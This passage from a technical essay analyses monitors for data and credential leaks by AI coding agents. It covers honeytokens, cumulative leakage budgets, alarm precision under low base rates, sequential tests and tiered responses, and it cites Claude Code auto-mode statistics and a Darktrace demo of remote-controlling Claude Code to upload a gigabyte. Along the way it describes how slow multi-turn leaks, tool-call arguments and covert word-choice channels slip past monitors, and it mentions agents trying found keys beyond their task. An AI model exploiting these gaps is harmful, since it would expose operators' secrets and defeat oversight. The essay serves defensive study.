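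The test is weak evidence about real leaks. Each method and setting had only 20 trials, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Metere built both the monitor and the encoders that tested it, and the paper is a preprint from Enclawed, the company behind the product. The test included no harmless messages, so a scanner that flagged every message would also have scored perfectly. The paper gives no false positive rate for ordinary messages, although Metere acknowledges that the scanner deliberately overestimates and can count a harmless attachment or a random identifier as a possible leak.

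Each trial also sent only one message through all the stages, so the result doesn't show how much the ledger contributed or whether a refilling budget would stop a leak spread over days. Metere doesn't claim to stop every leak, because an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message. The aim is to make the rate too low to be useful. The table at the start shows that one bit a minute is still enough to steal a key, though far too slow for a repository.

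### Planted credentials

A honeytoken is a fake credential that an operator plants so that any use or appearance of it reveals a leak. Nobody has a good reason to send the fake anywhere, so the operator doesn't need to know what normal behaviour looks like or how an attacker would send the data to detect a leak.

The operator can detect a leaked fake by waiting for someone to use it, for example to log in, or by searching the agent's output for it. Some commercial decoys are files that contact their owner over the network when someone opens them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that these alerts fail when a service in between strips out active content, as services that feed documents to a language model typically do. In the NordLayer case, a decoy of this kind, or one that waits for a login, would probably not have raised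 an alert, because the AI service had no reason to try the passwords. A search of outgoing text would have found a fake in the file the first time the assistant sent it.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, calculate how likely honeytokens are to catch an attacker who takes one credential. If the model can see m real credentials and k fakes, and the attacker picks one at random, then

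P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here β is the chance that the detector misses a fake that does leak. With three real credentials, one fake and a β of 1%, the chance of detection is 24.8%. With nine fakes it is 74.3%, and to reach 90% the operator would need 30. If the attacker takes every credential, as the NordLayer assistant did by sending the whole file, the first factor no longer matters and a single fake gives a 99% chance of detection.

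The formula assumes that an attacker can't tell which credentials are real. Chauhan and Revankar generate fakes with the same character patterns as real credentials of each type, so that entropy or an odd prefix doesn't give them away. But context can still reveal which credentials are real. The instructions in the NordLayer case gave the location of the working token. An attacker who could read them would take only that token, and the chance of detection would fall to zero however many fakes were in the file.

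It helps more to keep real credentials out of the model's view. In Chauhan and Revankar's prototype, the program that runs the tools keeps real credentials in a separate store and supplies them when a tool needs them. If the model sees only fakes, m is zero, and any leaked credential is a fake. A hijacked model then also has no real credentials to reveal in its replies, although it may still be able to misuse the tools.

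It is less certain how well honeytokens work in practice. Chauhan and Revankar's detector found every leak in a small set of scenarios. On a larger set of single-message attacks, searching the output for honeytokens caught only 30%. Neither test produced false alarms. The formula covers only attacks that leak a credential in a form the detector can recognise, or miss with a known probability β. *Optional Traps* (2026) adds that few studies of decoys aimed at AI attackers compare them with a system that has the same security fixes but no decoys. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the decoys or the fixes stopped an attack.

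Coding agents can also set off honeytokens with no attacker involved. An agent that tries every key it finds to get a failing test to run will eventually try a fake one. The alert is useful evidence that the agent overreached, but it isn't proof that someone hijacked it.

### Adding up what a conversation reveals

If an agent reveals one character of a password in each reply, no single reply contains the password or a fake one. Chauhan and Revankar therefore add up the leakage over a whole conversation. Ideally, the monitor would enforce

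Σ I(Yₜ; C | earlier replies and all messages so far) ≤ B

where C is the secret material, Yₜ is the reply at turn t, and B is a budget in bits. The quantity I, called mutual information, is the amount that the reply reveals about the secret beyond what the earlier part of the conversation had already revealed. If a reply repeats a character that the attacker already has, it adds nothing.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a language model, so the monitor estimates it. A small neural network receives the reply, the conversation so far, the real secret and 16 false alternatives, and assigns each of the 17 candidates a probability of being the real one. If it gives the real secret a probability of p, the score for that turn is log₂(17p). A network that can't distinguish the candidates gives the real secret a probability of 1/17, so the score is zero. The score is 3.09 bits at a probability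 of 1/2 and log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits, at certainty.

The score for a turn can't exceed 4.09 bits, even if the reply contains an entire 160-bit key. With a budget of 10 bits, two such replies total at most 8.17 bits. The monitor starts removing suspicious text when the total reaches 90% of the budget and blocks replies at 100%, so it can't act before the third reply.

Chauhan and Revankar rely on the honeytokens and a probe of the model's internal states, similar to the one in MIRAGE, to catch large leaks that happen in a single turn. The probe takes readings just before the model writes its first word and measures their Mahalanobis distance from readings on harmless prompts. Its AUROC on attacks not used in training was 0.998. Chauhan and Revankar warn that they tested it in a controlled setting, where they knew the location of the credentials in the prompt.

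The next table shows how the parts did on public collections of single-message attacks.

| System | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for honeytokens in the output | 30% | 0% |
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Full system without the probe | 71% | 0.8% |
| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full system | 94% | 1.8% |

For operators without access to the model's internal states, the relevant figure is the 71%.

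#### The test on slow leaks

None of those attacks leaked data over several turns. To test the cumulative score, Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each. Each conversation had four to eight turns with a small leak, 6.1 on average.

| Detector | Conversations detected | Average turn of detection | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring search for the secret | 0 of 50 | – | 0% |
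| Honeytokens | 3 of 50 | not given | 0% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on each turn separately | 6 of 50 | 18 | 4% |
| Cumulative score with a 10-bit budget | 45 of 50 | 9 | 0% |

The difference between 45 and 6 is far too large to be due to chance, which supports the idea that a monitor has to remember earlier turns to catch a slow leak. The 90% is less certain. With 50 conversations, the true rate could be between about 78% and 97%, and that range applies only to conversations written by the monitor's designers.

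Detection at turn 9 also comes fairly late. If the leaks were evenly spread, nearly three of the six had happened by then. This fits the ceiling, which keeps the monitor from responding before the third leak unless harmless turns add to the score. Most of the five missed conversations had their leaks near the start and ended before the total reached the threshold. A smaller budget would catch more of them but risk blocking more harmless conversations.

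The 0% false-block rate may tell us nothing about long harmless sessions. All 50 conversations contained attacks, and the study's harmless test set consisted of 1,000 prompts. If each prompt was a single request, a 10-bit budget could never have blocked any of them, because one turn scores at most 4.09 bits.

A cumulative score is most likely to cause false alarms in long sessions. If harmless replies scored 0.05 bits on average, they would use up the budget after 200 turns. *RoadmapBench* reports an average of 163 tool calls for GPT-5.4, which suggests that a coding agent can get close to 200 turns on a single task. The operator could subtract a small allowance each turn, as CUSUM does, but an attacker who leaked less than the allowance per turn would then never reach the threshold.

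Even when it works as designed, the score estimates only a lower bound on the information released, so the real leakage may be larger. Chauhan and Revankar state that it is a practical signal and doesn't prove that a conversation stayed within its budget. Metere's ledger instead counts the most information a string could carry, which makes it more likely to block harmless content.

#### Tool calls and new sessions

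The biggest gap for coding agents is that the prototype doesn't check structured tool-call arguments. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot, because many agents use credentials mainly in such calls. A coding agent could put a password in a shell command while giving the user a harmless reply. They recommend checking the arguments for fakes and adding them to the leakage score before the harness carries out the call. They haven't tested this, and it wouldn't cover data that a script reads and sends once it is running.

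The total also covers only one conversation, so it resets when a new one begins, as session caps do. An operator could store the total across sessions, but would have to decide which sessions to group. Grouping them by recipient makes sense for a slow leak, but over months, small errors on harmless sessions would add up too.

Even a total that never reset would add little in the NordLayer case, because the entire file left in the first session. The same recipient received nothing new in the next nine sessions unless the passwords had changed, so an ideal score would rise once and then stay flat.

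Repetition gives a monitor more chances to catch a leak, but it probably helped little here because the ten sessions were so similar. A check that missed the file in the first session would probably have missed it in the other nine for the same reason. If the chances had been independent, a check with a 20% chance of catching the leak in each session would have had an 89% chance of catching it at least once in ten.

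## How many alarms are false, and what should an alarm trigger?

A monitor that checks every session will flag some harmless ones, and in most organisations harmless sessions vastly outnumber attacks. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends on both the detector's accuracy and how common attacks are.

### From error rates to precision

Let π be the share of sessions that are attacks, r the detector's recall and f its false positive rate. Bayes' rule then gives the share of alarms that are real:

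precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector has a recall of 0.927 and a false positive rate of 0.071, like the boosted trees in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. For 10,000 sessions,

precision = 0.927 / (0.927 + 9,999 × 0.071) ≈ 0.0013

The detector will probably catch the attack, but it will also raise about 710 false alarms, so about 0.13% of its alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need 59 hours to check them all.

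The attack rate in this example is an assumption, and precision depends heavily on it:

| Share of sessions that are attacks | Precision |
|---|---|
| 86%, as in the RAS-Eval benchmark | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.13% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision, since even a detector that caught every attack would have a precision of only 0.14% at the lowest attack rate. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.927 / 9,999, or about 0.009%, which is one false alarm in roughly 10,800 harmless sessions. To be 95% confident that a detector was this good, an operator would have to run it on about 32,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm, whereas the test sets behind the 7.1% false positive rate had about 120 harmless sessions each.

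Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to a hypothetical small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would raise one false alarm a day and two real ones. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and precision would fall to about 2%. The attack rate was an assumption here too. The anomaly detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates at least ten times too high for this network, while some other detectors came close to the required rate.

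Axelsson also expected people to start ignoring alarms well before there were too many to check. No experiments had tested this in computer security at the time, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false.

The absence of an alarm is also less informative than it seems. In the example, a session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack before the detector runs, and about a 1 in 127,000 chance if the detector raises no alarm. Because attacks are so rare, a detector that never raised an alarm would still classify about 99.99% of sessions correctly.

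### Checking every call

Like an entropy check that scores a file in many windows, a monitor that checks each tool call has many chances to be wrong in one session. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per call, the share of harmless 200-call sessions with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

if the errors are independent. They often aren't, because a harmless habit that sets off the monitor once will probably do so again. The average stays at 0.2 false alarms per session, but the alarms fall in fewer sessions. If each affected session had ten of them, only 2% of sessions would be affected.

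Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that judges risky actions before the harness carries them out. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, if errors were independent, 55% of harmless sessions with 200 checked calls would have at least one false block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, had any block, whether correct or false. Shorter sessions, clustered errors and calls that skip the classifier could all explain the lower figure.

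An operator who will accept false alarms in 1% of 200-call sessions can divide the 1% by 200 and allow a false alarm rate of 0.005% per call. This works even if false alarms on different calls are correlated, but it requires a limit on the number of calls. In a session of 1,000 calls, the same setting allows a false alarm rate of up to 5%. Each call is also tested separately, so ten slightly suspicious calls never trigger an alarm together.

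### Tests that allow continuous watching

CUSUM adds up weak evidence, but on an endless stream of harmless sessions it will eventually raise a false alarm. Some newer sequential tests limit the chance of that ever happening by using an e-process, a running score that starts at 1. After each observation, the monitor multiplies the score by a factor that averages at most 1 if the behaviour is harmless. Under Ville's inequality, the chance of such a score ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. If the monitor raises an alarm at 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs and however often someone checks the score.

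A simple factor for an event that either happens or doesn't is

factor = 1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, q is the highest plausible rate of the event in harmless work, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. The monitor has to choose λ before it sees the outcome.

Suppose a monitor records whether each session in a repository contacts a new domain, and at most 10% of harmless sessions do. With λ = 2, a session that contacts a new domain multiplies the score by 2.8, and any other session multiplies it by 0.8. If 10% of harmless sessions contact new domains, the factor averages 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. Five consecutive sessions with new domains would raise the score from 1 to 172 and set off the alarm. If half the sessions contacted new domains, the alarm would typically go off after about a dozen sessions.

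Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, applied this method to a hijacked server that runs a language model and leaks data, such as the model's weights, through small changes in its choice of words. A trusted machine repeats each request and compares the words. But rounding differences also change some words, and between 41% and 87% of harmless responses contained at least one mismatch.

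For comparison, they took an existing rule that labels individual tokens as dangerous and raised an alarm at the first token it labeled. Over 250 responses, this flagged at least 98% of harmless streams on every model. The rule's designers hadn't specified how to combine tokens over time, so they hadn't recommended this use.

The e-process, which counted whole responses, had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and it raised none in the test. It also caught every attack by a server without access to the random numbers used to choose words, typically within 6 to 14 responses. A server with access to them could hide its changes among the harmless mismatches. On two of the four models, the e-process almost never detected this within 250 responses.

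One of the undetected attacks carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a 160-bit access key would take about 5,300 tokens, or 19 responses of the length used in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such a low rate may hinder the theft of a whole model but doesn't protect small secrets.

An operator of coding agents can use the method but not its comparison with a trusted machine, because an agent that repeats a task will usually take different steps. The operator has to choose events whose frequency in harmless work can be estimated from past sessions. As with caps, the result holds only while new harmless work resembles those sessions. Counting sessions is probably safer than counting calls, since one network call makes another more likely.

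*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applied a related test to agents while they worked, to predict failed tasks rather than attacks. After each step, a language model scores the agent's progress, and the test calculates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. The test has to estimate this ratio from data, so Ville's inequality no longer applies exactly. The researchers therefore took the highest ratio from each run in a group of successful runs and set the threshold near the top of those values.

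This gives a weaker guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds for most calibration samples but not necessarily all, which allows a more sensitive alarm. By the formula in *E-valuator*, an operator who wants 95% confidence in a false positive rate of at most 1% needs at least 299 clean sessions to set the threshold.

On one set of questions, with false positives allowed up to 40%, the method caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of successful ones. A simple cutoff on the language model's scores caught 84% of failing runs but flagged 60% of successful ones. The improvement is large, but a 40% false positive rate is far too high for a security alarm.

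Even with sequential tests, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. If one of 10,000 sessions is an attack and each session has its own test with a 1% false positive rate, there may be 100 false alarms. A single test on the whole fleet could keep the chance of any false alarm at 1%, but its alarm wouldn't identify the session responsible.

### When several signals agree

Suppose an agent reads a file of credentials, contacts a new destination, and sends it a high-entropy string. Each of these is common in harmless work, but the combination is more suspicious. The rates in this table are invented:

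| Signal | Share of attacks | Share of harmless sessions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a credential file | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| Contacts a new destination | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Sends a high-entropy string | 60% | 4% | 15 |
| All three, if independent | 43% | 0.02% | 2,160 |

With one attack in 10,000 sessions, an alarm that required all three signals would have a precision of 18%. That is over a hundred times the precision in the first example, but the alarm would miss more than half the attacks. An alarm that required any one of the three signals would catch 99% of attacks but flag 18% of harmless sessions.

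The 18% precision holds only if the three signals are independent, and they aren't. A program that logs in to a service normally reads a key and sends it, and the key is a high-entropy string. If the service is new to the project, a single harmless task produces all three signals. If this happened in one harmless session in 200, about 50 harmless sessions in 10,000, rather than two, would show all three signals, and precision would fall below 1%.

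Adding a signal helps most when the harmless events that trigger it differ from those that trigger the existing signals. In this example, the monitor could check whether the key belongs to the service that receives it. A database key sent to the database provider is probably a login, but the same key sent anywhere else is probably a leak. This check separates logins from leaks much better than another measure of how random the string looks.

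Overlapping signals need care in sequential tests too. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tracked seven events, from any mismatch to only the most unusual ones, so one very unusual mismatch triggered all seven. If each event multiplied its score by 2.8, multiplying the seven scores together would give about 1,350 after one response, well above the alarm threshold of 200. They averaged the scores instead, which gives 2.8. The average remains valid however closely the events are related, but it can delay an alarm, because a single score has to reach 1,400 to trigger one by itself.

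Anthropic uses checks that examine different evidence. One scans files, web pages and command output for hidden instructions before the agent reads them. Another, a classifier that evaluates the agent's actions, receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so instructions hidden in a file, web page or command output can't reach it directly.

In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections worked on any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the extra checks add.

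The classifier has two stages and blocks an action only if both flag it. The fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the more careful second stage reduced that to 0.4%. The second stage also increased the share of attempts to steal data that the classifier missed, from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial cases. For real actions that had gone beyond the user's instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. There were only 52 of these actions, so the true value of the 17% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

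### What to do about an alarm

A low-precision alarm can still justify a response if the response is cheap. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, H the harm that the response would prevent, and C its cost when the alarm is false, responding is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C

Suppose a leak would cost $50,000, and needlessly cutting the network wastes $20 of a developer's time. Cutting the network is worthwhile if the alarm's precision is above 0.04%, so even the alarm with 0.13% precision justifies it. Replacing all the credentials might cost $500, which would require a precision of about 1%. These thresholds apply only if the response comes in time to prevent all the harm.

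They also leave out how people react to repeated interruptions. Developers who lose their network connection 710 times for one real attack will probably look for a way to switch the monitor off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission prompts bypassed.

An operator can therefore reserve the most disruptive responses for the strongest evidence:

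| Evidence | Response | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| High-entropy string in a source file | Log it | Almost none |
| Several weak signals in one session | Slow the session and queue it for review | Some delay |
| Credential file read, then a request to a new destination | Hold the request and ask a person | The agent waits and someone has to look |
| The held request also contains a high-entropy string | Cut the network but allow local work | Downloads and uploads fail |
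| A known secret or a honeytoken in outgoing text | Stop the session and replace the credentials | Lost work, and programs that use the old credentials may fail |

The monitor has to hold a suspicious request before it leaves, because cutting the network afterwards can't bring the data back. A stolen key can still work after the session is stopped, so the operator has to replace it, and preferably every other credential the session could read. The operator should also save the logs and the agent's files before shutting anything down, so that someone can later work out what happened.

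Auto mode responds more mildly to a single suspicious action. It blocks the action, gives the agent the reason, and instructs it to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it prompts the user. If nobody is there, it ends the run. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, 20 false blocks would take an average of 5,000 harmless calls. Three false blocks in a row are more likely than if errors were independent, because an agent that needs a particular harmless action may try it again in a similar form.

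#### How well do people check?

Asking a person for approval helps only if they read the request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected the command about 17% of the time early in a session but about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

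The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. The comparison also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones each side would have blocked. Anthropic ran the study in support of its own product. But these limitations don't easily explain the decline over a session, which matches what Axelsson expected.

People seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. In ordinary use, Claude Code users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan is a much bigger decision, though, and users may reject one because they want something different. Still, a reviewer is more likely to notice a problem if questions are rare and show what the user asked for, what the agent read, and where the data would go.

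A classifier isn't subject to fatigue, but it can misjudge what the user wanted. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. This is a second-hand account, and another language model did most of the labelling. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows certain kinds of action without a check. The figures show how much the 17% depends on the cases tested, but they don't predict results on ordinary requests.

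Every response also causes some delay. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the mode may slightly affect the cost and speed of tool calls. Waiting for a person takes much longer, especially at night. The operator can limit the delay by holding only the suspicious request and letting the agent continue other work.

### Why prevention comes first

A preventive control works without estimating whether a session is an attack. A network allowlist, for example, blocks every destination that isn't on it, whoever makes the request. It also blocks some legitimate requests, but the reason is clear and an administrator can fix the problem once by adding the destination to the list.

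NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block connections to arbitrary addresses, writes outside the project folder, and writes to configuration files anywhere. The operating system should enforce the write limits so that they also apply to programs the agent starts. A file outside the project may run automatically when the user next opens a terminal, and a changed configuration file may run commands outside the sandbox. NVIDIA therefore says that an agent should never be able to change its own configuration, even with the user's approval.

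For other exceptions, NVIDIA recommends asking the user every time, because approving an action once shouldn't permit all later ones. This could produce so many prompts that people stop reading them. To avoid that, NVIDIA recommends allowing ordinary work in the project folder and a short list of known operations without asking, and blocking a company-wide list of actions that no user can approve. That should leave only unusual requests for a person to judge.

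NVIDIA also recommends keeping secrets from the agent and supplying them only where a program needs them, as Chauhan and Revankar's prototype does. Sandboxes need to be cleared regularly because code and secrets accumulate in them.

Prevention also makes detection easier. If agents normally reach only listed addresses, an attempt to contact any other address is a stronger sign of an attack. In the invented example, 90% of attacks and 10% of harmless sessions contacted a new destination, a ratio of 9. If an allowlist reduced the harmless share to 0.5% while 90% of attacks still tried, the ratio would rise to 180.

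These controls don't cover everything an agent can do. An agent allowed to edit the project folder can also delete everything in it, so the operator still needs backups and a cap on deletions. Data can also leave through the model provider's server, as it did in the NordLayer leak, because an allowlist has to permit that server.

### A gigabyte through a permitted address

In November 2026 the security company Darktrace showed how much data can leave this way. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*, researchers took over a developer's machine on a simulated company network and used the stored Claude credentials to control Claude Code remotely. The agent found a one-gigabyte file and uploaded it to Anthropic's file storage. The instructions and the file both travelled through the address Claude Code normally uses to reach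 its model.

The attack used no flaw in Claude's platform, and Darktrace has not seen it outside the laboratory. The attacker had to start with a compromised machine and stolen credentials. But once the attacker had those, an allowlist of addresses couldn't stop the upload without cutting the agent off from its model.

The amount of data might still have revealed the attack, although it wouldn't reveal the theft of a single password. In the earlier example, where the history grows by 2,000 tokens a turn, 100 model calls send about 10.1 million tokens, or about 40 megabytes at four characters per token. A gigabyte is roughly 25 times that amount.

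Darktrace recommends comparing an agent's ratio of data sent to data received with its usual ratio. A high ratio alone proves little, because a coding agent normally sends far more than it receives. Darktrace also suggests looking for unusual command arguments and matching traffic to the programs the agent starts. Help Net Security gives no recall or false positive rate for these signals.

An operator can restrict what an approved channel allows, so it seems too strong to argue, as Darktrace's chief AI officer Tim Bazalgette does, that only behaviour can distinguish safe use of the channel from unsafe use. A proxy that can read the requests could allow model calls and block file uploads to the same address, if developers don't need those uploads. Bazalgette himself recommends short-lived keys with narrow permissions. In the test, a standard key gave access to the storage feature that carried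 the instructions, but credentials from an ordinary user login would not have.
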